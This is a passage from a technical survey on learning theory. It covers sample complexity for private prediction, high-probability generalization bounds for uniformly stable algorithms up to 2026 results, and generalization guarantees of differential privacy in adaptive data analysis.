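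Applying the label-flipping conversion to the stable learner, with $\gamma = \alpha\varepsilon/2$, gives private prediction with about $d/(\varepsilon\alpha^2)$ examples. Dagan and Feldman's second algorithm relabels the data with a classifier chosen in a similar way. Because the new labels come from a function in the class, the algorithm can then use the soft majority vote for the realizable case. It needs $d^2/(\varepsilon\alpha) + d/\alpha^2$ examples, which is fewer when $\alpha$ is small but grows quadratically in $d$.

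*Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) removed the extra factor of $d$. Its algorithm also chooses a classifier to relabel a random subset of about $\varepsilon n$ records, then runs the vote on that subset. Scoring the candidate classifiers is difficult because using only the subset wastes most of the data, but using the error on the full dataset breaks the privacy proof, since two candidates that agree on almost the whole subset may disagree everywhere else.

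They give each candidate $h$ the score

$$\min_{f \in C}\ \big\{\text{disagreement of } h \text{ and } f \text{ on the subset} + \text{error of } f \text{ on the remaining data}\big\},$$

where lower is better. A candidate scores well if it resembles, on the subset, some classifier that does well on the rest. Candidates that agree on all but one record of the subset now have nearly equal scores. If the replaced record is outside the subset, the exponential mechanism protects it at level $\varepsilon$. If it is inside, the algorithm protects it only at a constant level, but this happens with probability of about $\varepsilon$, which brings the overall parameter back to order $\varepsilon$.

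The table compares these bounds for $d = 10$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The numbers leave out constants and logarithms, so they show only the relative sizes.

| Agnostic private prediction | Sample size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dwork and Feldman, noisy average | $d/(\varepsilon\alpha^3)$ | 800,000 |
| Dagan and Feldman, stable learner with flipping | $d/(\varepsilon\alpha^2)$ | 40,000 |
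| Dagan and Feldman, relabelling | $d^2/(\varepsilon\alpha) + d/\alpha^2$ | 24,000 |
| Li and colleagues | $d/(\varepsilon\alpha) + d/\alpha^2$ | 6,000 |
| No privacy | $d/\alpha^2$ | 4,000 |

The bound of Li and colleagues matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and it has the same form as the optimal bound for stable learning, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\gamma$. Learning a class with $\varepsilon$-private predictions therefore takes about as much data as learning it with $\varepsilon$-stable predictions. The factor of $1/\alpha$ in the label-flipping conversion comes from the conversion itself and is not needed to learn with private predictions.

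### Many queries

All these sample sizes are for a single answer, and the privacy parameters add up over multiple answers. With the tighter form of composition, $k$ answers, each with a small parameter $\varepsilon$, have a combined parameter of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$. To keep the total fixed, the parameter for each answer must shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so in the realizable case the sample size grows to about $d\sqrt{k}$ for constant accuracy and privacy. Giving 10,000 answers therefore takes about 100 times as much data as giving one.

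For thresholds on $N$ points, the number of training examples must grow with $N$ if the predictor always answers from a model fixed by its training data. Someone could query every point and write down the answers. If the answers were private as a whole, the list would be a private model, which takes at least about $\log^* N$ examples to learn.

*Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023), by Naor and colleagues, avoids this problem by letting the predictor also learn from the queries, which come from the same distribution as the training data and provide a steady supply of unlabelled examples. But if earlier queries influence later answers, those answers may leak information about the people who asked. The predictor therefore has to protect the queries as well as the training data, even from an attacker who chooses queries after seeing earlier answers. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction*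 (2024) restates the privacy condition to require that the attacker's views in the two cases being compared satisfy the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ bound, however many rounds the interaction lasts. An initial sample of about $d^2$ labelled examples is enough for an unlimited number of queries.

Queries in practice may not follow the training distribution. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) studies the case where an adversary chooses the queries and only the training data must be kept private. Its algorithm trains classifiers on disjoint parts of the data and takes a noisy vote on each query. Almost all the privacy loss comes from close votes, where roughly half the classifiers choose each label, so the total loss depends on how many votes are close.

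The algorithm limits that number by answering each close vote with a random label and from then on considering only classifiers that agree with the answer. If the adversary fixes all $k$ queries in advance, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label them in at most about $k^d$ ways. Each random answer has at least an even chance of eliminating half or more of the remaining labelings, so after about $d\log k$ close votes only one labeling is left, and the remaining classifiers agree on every later query.

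Each random answer may be wrong and can make the remaining classifiers slightly less accurate. With $d\log k$ close votes, each part of the data must be large enough to estimate errors to within about $\alpha/(d\log k)$, which takes about $d^3\log^2 k$ examples for constant $\alpha$. The number of parts is about $\sqrt{d}\,\log^{1.5} k$, because the privacy loss from the close votes accumulates. Multiplying the two gives a total of $d^{3.5}\log^{3.5} k$ examples.

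| How the queries arise | Labelled examples, for constant accuracy and privacy |
|---|---|
| Any $k$ queries, by composition | $d\sqrt{k}$ |
| All $k$ queries known before the first answer | $d\log k$ |
| Drawn from the training distribution | $d^{1.5}$ |
| Drawn from the training distribution, with privacy for the queries | $d^2$ |
| Fixed in advance by an adversary but revealed one at a time | $d^{3.5}\log^{3.5} k$ |

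The last bound is much better than composition when $k$ is very large, but its high powers make it worse for smaller $k$. For $d = 10$, if we take the formulas literally, with natural logarithms and no constants, composition needs less data until $k$ reaches almost $10^{16}$.

The counting argument requires the queries to be fixed in advance. For an adversary who chooses each query after seeing the previous answers, Yan's result covers only halfspaces, which classify points by a linear boundary. Each close vote confines the remaining candidate halfspaces to a hyperplane in the parameter space. In $p$ dimensions, this can happen at most $p + 1$ times before only one candidate is left, and the algorithm needs about $p^{5.5}\log k$ examples. It is an open question whether other classes allow a similar bound against such an adversary.

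## How well does a uniformly stable algorithm generalize?

Averaged over all possible samples, the generalization gap of an algorithm with uniform stability $\gamma$ is at most $\gamma$. On a single sample the gap can be larger. With probability at least $1-\beta$ it is at most of order

$$\gamma\log(1/\beta) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{n}},$$

and no bound that uses only $\gamma$ and $n$ can improve on this by more than a constant factor. It took researchers 24 years to get from Bousquet and Elisseeff's first high-probability bound to this one. The first large improvement on the way came from a proof technique for differentially private algorithms.

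### The exchange argument

The bound on the average gap has a short proof. Draw one more record $z$ from $P$, independently of the sample $S$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z$ in place of $z_i$. Since $z_i$ and $z$ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging them doesn't affect any expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S), z_i)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S^{(i)}), z)].$$

Both sides are the expected loss of a model on one of its own training records. But $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ are neighbouring datasets, so by uniform stability the right side is within $\gamma$ of $\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S), z)]$, the expected loss on new data. Averaging over $i$ gives

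$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R_P - R_S]\big| \le \gamma.$$

The argument compares two models at the point $z$, which is a training record for only one of them, so the definition of uniform stability has to include the replaced record among the test points. The one-nearest-neighbour classifier is stable on average at fresh points, but its training error is zero when all inputs are distinct, because every training point is its own nearest neighbour. If the labels are fair coin flips, its error on new data is ½, so the average gap between the two errors is ½ at every sample size.

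### From the average to a single sample

In practice we have one sample, and a small average gap doesn't guarantee a small gap on that sample. The gap can be large and positive on some samples, large and negative on others, and still average to zero. An algorithm that always returns the same model has $\gamma = 0$ and an average gap of zero, but its gap on one sample is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, because sample averages fluctuate by that much.

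By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds its mean divided by $\beta$ with probability at most $\beta$. The generalization gap can be negative, so applying the inequality requires a bound on the mean of its absolute value. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved such a bound in 2010, of order $\gamma + 1/\sqrt{n}$, but only for algorithms that minimize the empirical risk.

The resulting bound also grows like $1/\beta$, which is a problem when an algorithm runs many times. Feldman and Vondrák give the example of tuning, where one trains many models with different settings and keeps the one with the lowest empirical error. If the total failure probability for 1,000 models is to be 0.01, the bound for each model should fail with probability at most 0.00001. A bound proportional to $1/\beta$ then grows by a factor of 1,000, while one proportional to $\log(1/\beta)$ grows by a factor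 of 2.5.

### McDiarmid's inequality and the factor of √n

Bousquet and Elisseeff obtained logarithmic dependence on $\beta$ from McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent random variables. If a function $f$ of $n$ independent records has sensitivity $c$, then

$$\Pr\big[f(S) - \mathbb{E}f(S) \ge t\big] \le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{nc^2}\right).$$

To apply the inequality, we need the sensitivity of the gap $R_P - R_S$. Replacing one record changes the loss at every point by at most $\gamma$, so $R_P$ changes by at most $\gamma$. The average $R_S$ changes by at most $\gamma$ for the same reason, plus at most $1/n$ because one of the records in the average is different. The gap therefore has sensitivity at most $2\gamma + 1/n$. Together with the bound on the mean, this shows that with probability at least $1-\beta$,

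$$R_P - R_S \le \gamma + \Big(2\gamma + \frac{1}{n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\beta)}{2}}.$$

The published formula has $2\gamma$ and $4\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$ and $2\gamma$, because Bousquet and Elisseeff define stability by removing a record.

The bound has the right order when $\gamma$ is about $1/n$, but it multiplies $\gamma$ by $\sqrt{n}$. At $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the usual level in convex learning, the bound is about $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)}$ for any sample size. This is 3.0 at $\beta = 0.01$, which is useless for losses in $[0,1]$ because the generalization gap can't exceed 1.

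An example adapted from Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, shows where the inequality loses so much. Let each record be a random sign $x_i = \pm 1$, let $T$ be the sum of the $n$ training signs, and let the learned model have loss $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma}{2}Tx$ at the point $x$. Changing one sign changes $T$ by 2 and the loss by $\gamma$, so the learner is $\gamma$-stable. (For now, ignore samples on which the loss would leave $[0,1]$.) The expected loss on new data is ½ and the average training loss is $\frac{1}{2} - \gamma T^2/(2n)$, so the gap is

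$$\frac{\gamma T^2}{2n}.$$

Since $T^2$ has mean $n$, the average gap is $\gamma/2$. If all the training signs are equal, changing one of them changes the gap by almost $2\gamma$, as the sensitivity bound allows. But on a typical sample $|T|$ is around $\sqrt{n}$, so changing one sign changes the gap by only about $2\gamma/\sqrt{n}$. McDiarmid's inequality uses the worst-case change for every sample, which accounts for the extra factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Because $T/\sqrt{n}$ is close to a normal variable, the gap in this example exceeds about $\gamma\ln(1/\beta)$ with probability around $\beta$. The bound that researchers eventually proved for all stable algorithms depends on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the same way.

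### A proof borrowed from differential privacy

In 2018 Feldman and Vondrák reduced the dependence on $\gamma$ from $\gamma\sqrt{n}$ to $\sqrt{\gamma}$, without further assumptions about the algorithm. They adapted a method that Nissim and Stemmer devised to show that differentially private algorithms generalize.

Take $m$ independent samples $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of $n$ records each, run $A$ on every one, and let $v_1, \dots, v_m$ be the resulting gaps. If a large gap has probability $\beta$ on one sample, then among about $1/\beta$ samples at least one is likely to have a large gap. So it is enough to bound the expected value of the largest gap. More exactly, let

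$$t = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0, v_1, \dots, v_m\}\big].$$

By Markov's inequality, the maximum reaches $t$ with probability at most ½. If a single gap reaches $t$ with probability $q$, then all $m$ gaps stay below $t$ with probability $(1-q)^m$, which must be at least ½. So $q \le 1 - 2^{-1/m} \le \ln 2/m$. For $\beta = 0.01$, 70 samples are enough.

The exchange argument would bound the expected gap of a run fixed in advance, but changing one record could change which run has the largest gap. Feldman and Vondrák therefore pick a run with the exponential mechanism, using the gaps $v_j$ and a constant 0 as scores. Each record belongs to only one of the samples, so each score has sensitivity at most $\Delta = 2\gamma + 1/n$. The choice is $\varepsilon$-differentially private with respect to all $mn$ records, and the expected gap of the selected run is at most $(2\Delta/\varepsilon)\ln(m+1)$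 below the expected maximum.

It remains to bound the expected gap of the selected run, using the exchange argument again. Write $\mathbf{S}$ for the whole collection of samples and $q_j(\mathbf{S})$ for the probability of selecting run $j$. Put a fresh record $z$ in place of the $i$-th record of $S_j$, and call the new sample $S_j'$ and the new collection $\mathbf{S}'$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_j(\mathbf{S})\,\ell(A(S_j), z)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[q_j(\mathbf{S})\,\big(\ell(A(S_j'), z) + \gamma\big)\big] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[q_j(\mathbf{S}')\,\ell(A(S_j'), z)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[q_j(\mathbf{S})].$$

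The first inequality follows from uniform stability and the second from differential privacy. In the last expression, $z$ is a training record of $S_j'$, so the expectation is an expected training loss. Averaging over $i$ and summing over $j$ shows that the selected run's expected loss on new data is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its expected training loss, plus $\gamma$. Since the training loss is at most 1, its expected gap is at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \gamma$. With a single run and no selection, $\varepsilon$ is zero and this is the original bound of $\gamma$.

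Combining the two estimates gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0, v_1, \dots, v_m\}\big] \le e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \gamma + \frac{2(2\gamma + 1/n)}{\varepsilon}\ln(m+1).$$

With a small $\varepsilon$ the choice hardly depends on the data, but the selected gap may be far below the maximum. With a large $\varepsilon$ the selected gap is close to the maximum, but we can say less about its expected value. The best compromise sets $\varepsilon$ near $\sqrt{(2\gamma + 1/n)\ln(m+1)}$, which is where the square root of $\gamma$ comes from. After simplifying, Feldman and Vondrák conclude that with probability at least $1-\beta$,

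$$R_P - R_S \le 8\sqrt{\Big(2\gamma + \frac{1}{n}\Big)\ln(8/\beta)}.$$

This bound tends to zero whenever $\gamma$ does.

The private selection is only a step in the proof. Nobody needs to draw the extra samples, and nobody could run the exponential mechanism, because its scores include each model's population risk, which depends on the unknown distribution $P$. $A$ itself trains once on one sample, can be deterministic, and need not be private.

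The same method also yields classical results of probability theory. If $A$ ignores its data, then $\gamma = 0$ and the bound is of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)/n}$, which is Hoeffding's inequality for sample averages, but with a worse constant. In 2017 Steinke and Ullman re-derived the Bernstein, Hoeffding and Chernoff inequalities this way. In the same year Nissim and Stemmer used the method to extend McDiarmid's inequality to functions with high or even unbounded sensitivity.

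### From √γ to γ

Feldman and Vondrák's 2018 paper also contains a bound on the mean square of the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_P - R_S)^2\big] \le 16\gamma^2 + \frac{2}{n}.$$

The typical size of the gap is therefore of order $\gamma + 1/\sqrt{n}$, which suggested that a high-probability bound could also be linear in $\gamma$. The proof of this inequality doesn't use privacy. It evaluates each record $z_i$ on a model trained with a fresh record in its place, which changes the gap by at most $2\gamma$. Let $L_i$ be the loss at $z_i$ minus that model's population risk. The square of the average of $L_1, \dots, L_n$ expands into $n$ squared terms, which contribute at most $1/n$ in total, and products $L_iL_j$ with $i \neq j$. Each product would have mean zero if neither model depended on $z_i$ or $z_j$. Uniform stability makes that dependence weak, so the mean is at most of order $\gamma^2$.

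None of the later improvements uses differential privacy either. In 2019 Feldman and Vondrák showed that with probability at least $1-\beta$ the gap is at most a constant times

$$\gamma\log(n)\log(n/\beta) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{n}}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that McDiarmid's inequality is less loose on a small sample. Divide the data into blocks of $n'$ records. The gap on the whole sample is the average of the gaps on the blocks. If we fix all the records outside one block, the algorithm becomes a $\gamma$-stable function of $n'$ records, and McDiarmid's inequality bounds the gap on that block by about $\gamma\sqrt{n'} + 1/\sqrt{n'}$. The best block size is $n' = 1/\gamma$, which gives a bound of about $2\sqrt{\gamma}$ and already matches the rate from the privacy proof.

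To go further, Feldman and Vondrák reduce the range of the losses, because the term $1/\sqrt{n'}$ is only that large if the losses vary over all of $[0,1]$. When the records outside a block are fixed, the loss at a test point usually stays within about $\gamma\sqrt{n'}$ of its mean, so they subtract the mean and clamp the remainder to a narrow range. They spend most of the proof ensuring that the clamping preserves both the stability of the algorithm and the mean of the gap. Repeating the procedure over about $\log n$ levels produces the factor $\log n$ in the bound.

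The new rate improved the guarantees for convex learning. Adding a penalty of weight $\lambda$ to the average loss gives $\gamma$ of order $1/(\lambda n)$ and adds about $\lambda$ to the excess risk. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the excess risk is about $n^{-1/3}$ if the gap is of order $\sqrt{\gamma}$, but about $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the gap is of order $\gamma + 1/\sqrt{n}$. With a million records, these rates are 0.01 and 0.001. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had conjectured the better rate in 2010. The 2019 bound also gave the first nearly optimal high-probability guarantees for stochastic gradient descent that makes more than one pass over the data.

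Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy simplified the problem in 2020 and lowered the first term to $\gamma\log(n)\log(1/\beta)$. For each record $z_i$, let $g_i$ be the population risk minus the loss at $z_i$ of the model trained with a fresh record in place of $z_i$, averaged over the fresh record. When the other records are fixed, $g_i$ has mean zero, because $z_i$ is new data for this model. Changing another record changes $g_i$ by at most $2\gamma$. The average of $g_1, \dots, g_n$ differs from the generalization gap by at most $2\gamma$, so it is enough to bound the sum of such weakly dependent variables. They proved a bound with a factor of $\log n$ and asked whether the factor was necessary.

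### Removing the last logarithm

In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that it is not. They bound the moments of the gap. For every $p \ge 2$,

$$\big(\mathbb{E}\,|R_P - R_S|^p\big)^{1/p} \le 33p\gamma + \sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}.$$

Markov's inequality, applied to the $p$-th power of the gap, implies that the gap exceeds $e$ times the right side with probability at most $e^{-p}$. Setting $p = \ln(1/\beta)$ gives a bound of order $\gamma\log(1/\beta) + \sqrt{\log(1/\beta)/n}$ for every $\beta \le e^{-2}$.

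The proof splits each $g_i$ into two parts. The first is the mean of $g_i$ given $z_i$. It depends on a single record, so these means are independent across $i$ and produce only the ordinary sampling error. The second part, $h_i$, measures how $z_i$ interacts with the rest of the data. It has mean zero given $z_i$, and also given all the other records. Earlier proofs bounded the interactions by grouping the records into blocks at $\log_2 n$ different scales and adding up the contributions, which introduced the logarithm. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen treat all the interactions at once.

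They begin with the case where the data are $n$ random signs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. There $h_i$ must equal $x_i$ times a function of the other signs. To bound the moments of $\sum_i h_i$, they bound the mean of its exponential, and this comes down to showing that

$$\mathbb{E}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + x_i a_i(x)\big)$$

stays below a constant that doesn't depend on $n$. Here $a_i$ is a small multiple of $h_i/x_i$. It doesn't depend on $x_i$, its absolute value is at most a small constant $c$, and flipping any other sign changes it by at most $2c/n$. A crude estimate of the product would be $(1+c)^n$, which is far too large.

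Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen interpret the expectation as an expected count. They draw $u_1, \dots, u_n$ uniformly from $[-1,1]$ and define a random map that sends a sign vector $x$ to the vector whose $i$-th entry is $1$ if $u_i \le a_i(x)$ and $-1$ otherwise. The map sends $x$ to itself with probability $\prod_i \frac{1}{2}(1 + x_i a_i(x))$. Summing this probability over all $2^n$ sign vectors gives the expectation above, which therefore equals the expected value of $N$, the number of fixed points of the map.

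Such a map rarely has many fixed points. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both fixed and differ in $s$ positions. At each of those positions, $u_i$ must lie between $a_i(x)$ and $a_i(y)$, which are at most $2c(s-1)/n$ apart, so for small $s$ this is very unlikely. For large $s$, each condition is easier to meet, but there are more of them. Summing over all $y$ gives $\mathbb{E}[N(N-1)] \le K\,\mathbb{E}[N]$ for a constant $K$ of about 1.7. Every whole number $N$ satisfies $N \le 1 + N(N-1)/2$, so $\mathbb{E}[N] \le 1 + \frac{K}{2}\mathbb{E}[N]$, which means $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is below 6.5 for every $n$.

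They extend the argument from signs to arbitrary data by pairing each record with an independent copy and using a random sign to choose which of the two goes into the sample. Once the pairs are fixed, the only randomness left is in the signs.

*Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) gave a second proof in November 2026. It replaces the fixed-point argument with an estimate for a single operator that combines all pairs of records, and gives the moment bound $31p\gamma + 4\sqrt{p/n}$. The new method also works for vectors of any dimension, so it can bound the difference between the gradient on new data and the gradient on the training data. When records differ in influence, the method uses the root mean square of their individual stability parameters instead of the largest one.

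The November paper also improves the sampling term when the loss varies little. The new bound multiplies $\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)/n}$ by the standard deviation of the model's loss on new data and adds a term of order $\log(1/\beta)/n$. A loss in $[0,1]$ with mean $R_P$ has variance at most $R_P(1 - R_P)$, so the variance is small when the population risk is small. If both $\gamma$ and $R_P$ are of order $1/n$, the gap is of order $\log(1/\beta)/n$. For losses that are $L$-Lipschitz and $\lambda$-strongly convex, the paper shows that the excess risk of the empirical minimizer is at most of order $L^2\log(1/\beta)/(\lambda n)$, which answers a question from 2009.

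### Matching lower bounds

Some algorithms do have gaps this large. The sampling term is unavoidable even for an algorithm that ignores its data. The first lower bound to include the stability term came from Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. In their example each record points in one of $4n^2$ directions, either forwards or backwards, so a sample seldom contains the same direction twice. The learner predicts zero in directions that are not in the sample. In the others it moves its prediction a distance of order $\gamma$ towards the training record. That lowers the loss on the training record and raises it by the same amount on the record pointing the opposite way, so the loss on new data doesn't change on average. With an additional term for sampling error, the gap is at least

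$$\frac{\gamma}{4} + \frac{1}{32\sqrt{n}}$$

with probability at least $3/64$. This shows that both terms are needed at a fixed confidence level, but it doesn't show whether $\gamma$ must be multiplied by $\log(1/\beta)$ when $\beta$ is small.

The learner with random signs has a gap above $\gamma p$ with probability around $\beta$, where $p = \ln(1/\beta)$, but this doesn't settle the matter because its loss can vary too much. A gap of order $\gamma p$ requires $|T|$ to be of order $\sqrt{np}$, so the loss must vary by about $\gamma\sqrt{np}$. We can keep the loss in $[0,1]$ by clipping it, but Dewasurendra points out that clipping starts when $p$ is around $1/(\gamma^2 n)$, which is also where $\gamma p$ overtakes the sampling term $\sqrt{p/n}$. The clipped example therefore never isolates the stability term from the sampling term. The lower bound that Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy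 gave for their sums in 2020 has the same problem, because the individual variables can be as large as $n\gamma$.

Dewasurendra's solution, also from August 2026, gives every record exponentially many independent random signs in $n$, which we can think of as features. The sum of any one feature over the training set almost never reaches $n/4$, but there are so many features that one of them reaches this threshold with a probability that Dewasurendra can set to about $e^{-p/2}$. The learner gives a feature no weight while its sum is well below the threshold, and increases the weight steadily up to order $\gamma p$ as the sum approaches it. If exactly one feature reaches the threshold, the learner lowers the loss where that feature is positive and raises it where it is negative. The feature is positive in at least five eighths of the training records but only half of the population, so the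 training loss is lower than the loss on new data by an amount of order $\gamma p$.

In this construction the loss only has to vary by about $\gamma p$, which is much less than $\gamma\sqrt{np}$ when $p$ is small compared with $n$. The learner is stable because one record changes each feature's sum by at most 2, and therefore each weight by at most $\gamma$. By including groups of features for a range of values of $p$, Dewasurendra obtains a single learning problem in which the gap is at least a constant times

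$$\min\Big\{1,\ \gamma p + \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}\Big\}$$

with probability at least $e^{-p}$, for every $p$ from 1 up to a constant fraction of $n$.

The November paper also proves the lower bound, for every $n$ and every $p \ge 1$, with the constant $1/256$. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also look for a rare feature that is over-represented in the sample, but their features need only be pairwise independent, so at most $2^n$ different records are enough, whereas fully independent features require far more.

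These learners are artificial, but they show what we can conclude from $\gamma$ alone. To prove a smaller gap for a particular optimizer, we must use additional information, such as the curvature of the loss or the optimizer's stability on typical data.

### The bounds in numbers

The rates omit large constants. The table shows the values of the explicit bounds in two cases with $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$. The 2020 row uses the constants that the August paper quotes. The 2019 bound is missing because its constant is unspecified. Since losses lie in $[0,1]$, any bound above 1 is trivial.

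| Bound, with $p = \ln(1/\beta)$ | Formula | $n = 10^6$, $\gamma = 10^{-3}$, $\beta = 0.01$ | $n = 10^8$, $\gamma = 10^{-4}$, $\beta = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | $(4\gamma + \frac{1}{n})\sqrt{np/2} + 2\gamma$ | 6.1 | 12.9 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | $8\sqrt{(2\gamma + \frac{1}{n})\ln(8/\beta)}$ | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018, from the mean square | $\sqrt{(16\gamma^2 + \frac{2}{n})/\beta}$ | 0.042 | 13.4 |
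| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2020 | $e\big(2\gamma + 24\sqrt{2}\,p\gamma\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 4\sqrt{p/n}\big)$ | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026 | $e\big(33p\gamma + \sqrt{2p/n}\big)$ | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November 2026 | $e\big(31p\gamma + 4\sqrt{p/n}\big)$ | 0.41 | 0.18 |

In the first case, the bound on the average gap is 0.001, and the best high-probability bounds from 2026 are about 400 times larger. More careful calculation would improve some of the figures. With McDiarmid's inequality and the replacement convention, the 2002 figure falls from 6.1 to 3.0. The privacy proof with 70 samples, without its final simplifications, gives 0.56 instead of 0.93. The factor $\log n$, which equals 20 for a million records, makes the 2020 bound worse than the one from 2002.

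The 2018 bound on the mean square of the gap gives the best figure in the first case. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap exceeds ten times its root mean square with probability at most 0.01, which gives 0.042, a tenth of the 2026 figures. This bound grows like $1/\sqrt{\beta}$, so the newer bounds eventually become smaller as the failure probability $\beta$ shrinks. When $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$, this happens only at a failure probability of about 2 in 100,000, where all the bounds are close to 1 for a million records. With more data and much smaller failure probabilities, as in the second case, the 2026 bounds are clearly the best.

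The learner with random signs gives a lower limit on the largest possible gap once we clip its loss to $[0,1]$. With a million records and $\gamma = 0.001$, $|T|$ exceeds 2,576 in about 1% of samples. In those samples, the clipped model has loss 0 on the more common sign and 1 on the other, so its gap is at least 0.0013. For these numbers, the largest gap that a stable algorithm can have at 99% confidence is therefore between 0.0013 and 0.042.

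## What does differential privacy guarantee when the same data are reused?

If a differentially private algorithm uses a sample to choose a function, the function's average over the sample is, with high probability, close to its average over the population. This remains true when analysts choose new questions based on earlier answers, as long as the total privacy loss stays small. With Gaussian noise added to every answer, analysts can get accurate answers to about $n^2$ such questions from $n$ records, whereas exact sample averages can be far from the population averages after about $n$ questions.

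### Queries that depend on earlier answers

Analysts usually use the same records to select variables, fit a model, look at its errors and adjust it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) formalized this practice in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, and the problem is now called adaptive data analysis. An analyst sends statistical queries $q_1, \dots, q_k$ to a mechanism that holds the sample $S$. Each query is a function from records to $[0,1]$, and the analyst may choose it after seeing the earlier answers. The mechanism should answer $q_j$ with a number within $\alpha$ of the population average $q_j(P)$, although it can only compute the sample average $q_j(S)$.

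If the analyst fixes all $k$ queries in advance, about $\log(k)/\alpha^2$ records are enough for sample averages to answer them accurately. With 10,000 records, 1,001 such queries all have errors below 0.023 with probability 95%.

Exact sample averages can be poor estimates of population averages when an analyst chooses queries based on earlier answers. Suppose a sample has $n = 10{,}000$ records, each containing $k = 1{,}000$ independent fair bits. The analyst asks for the average of each bit and learns whether it is more often 1 or 0 in the sample. The last query equals 1 on a record if most of its bits match these more common values. Its population average is ½, but its sample average is about 0.60, by a normal approximation. In general the error is about $0.32\sqrt{k/n}$, so it reaches 0.1 after roughly $n/10$ queries.

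The first 1,000 answers in this attack are accurate, and each changes by at most $1/n$ when one record changes. The last query fails because it combines the small amounts of information that these answers reveal about the sample. The remedy in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis (2017)* is to require the distribution of the answers to be stable, instead of their values.

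### The generalization theorem

Frank McSherry had noticed by 2008 that privacy prevents overfitting on average. If an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private algorithm outputs a statistical query $q$, then the expected values of $q(P)$ and $q(S)$ differ by at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$. The proof follows the exchange argument for uniform stability and uses privacy to bound the effect of the exchange.

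Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved a version that holds with high probability. Let $A$ be $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private and let its output be a statistical query $q$. If

$$0 < \varepsilon < \frac{1}{3}, \qquad 0 < \delta < \frac{\varepsilon}{4}, \qquad n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4\varepsilon}{\delta},$$

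then

$$\Pr\big[\,|q(P) - q(S)| \ge 18\varepsilon\,\big] < \frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

The probability is over both the sample and the algorithm's randomness. The theorem also covers any function of the whole sample with sensitivity $\Delta$, but $18\varepsilon$ becomes $18\varepsilon\Delta n$.

To guarantee an error below 0.1 with probability 95%, we need $\varepsilon = 1/180$ and $\delta = 0.05\varepsilon \approx 0.0003$, and therefore about 142,000 records. This $\delta$ is about 40 times $1/n$, which would be far too large to protect people's records but is small enough to guarantee the error, because a few exposed records hardly change a sample average.

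Feldman and Vondrák later adapted this proof to uniform stability. An imaginary monitor runs $A$ on $T = \lfloor\varepsilon/\delta\rfloor$ independent samples. It then uses the exponential mechanism, with weights proportional to $e^{\varepsilon n \cdot \text{gap}}$, to select a query whose sample average is far above its population average. It also considers $1 - q$ for every query $q$, to catch sample averages that are far below the population average.

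If a single run produced a gap of $18\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta/\varepsilon$, the expected largest gap would be at least $9\varepsilon$, and the expected gap of the selected query would fall short of that by at most $\ln(2T)/(\varepsilon n)$.

But running $A$ costs $\varepsilon$ and the selection costs $2\varepsilon$, so the monitor is $(3\varepsilon, \delta)$-private. The exchange argument then bounds the expected gap of its selected query by $e^{3\varepsilon} - 1 + T\delta$, which is below $6.2\varepsilon$. With $n$ as large as the theorem requires, both statements cannot be true. (Bassily and colleagues charge only $\varepsilon$ for the selection, but for statistical queries the constant 18 holds with the larger charge too.)

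The same method handles a whole sequence of queries. The monitor looks through all the queries and answers of each run and picks the worst one. This is post-processing, so it adds nothing to the privacy loss. For statistical queries, Bassily and colleagues conclude that a mechanism answers all $k$ queries to within $\alpha$ of the population averages with probability $1 - \beta$ if it satisfies two conditions:

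- The $k$ answers together are $(\alpha/64,\ \alpha\beta/32)$-differentially private.
- With probability at least $1 - \alpha\beta/16$, all the answers are within $\alpha/8$ of the sample averages.

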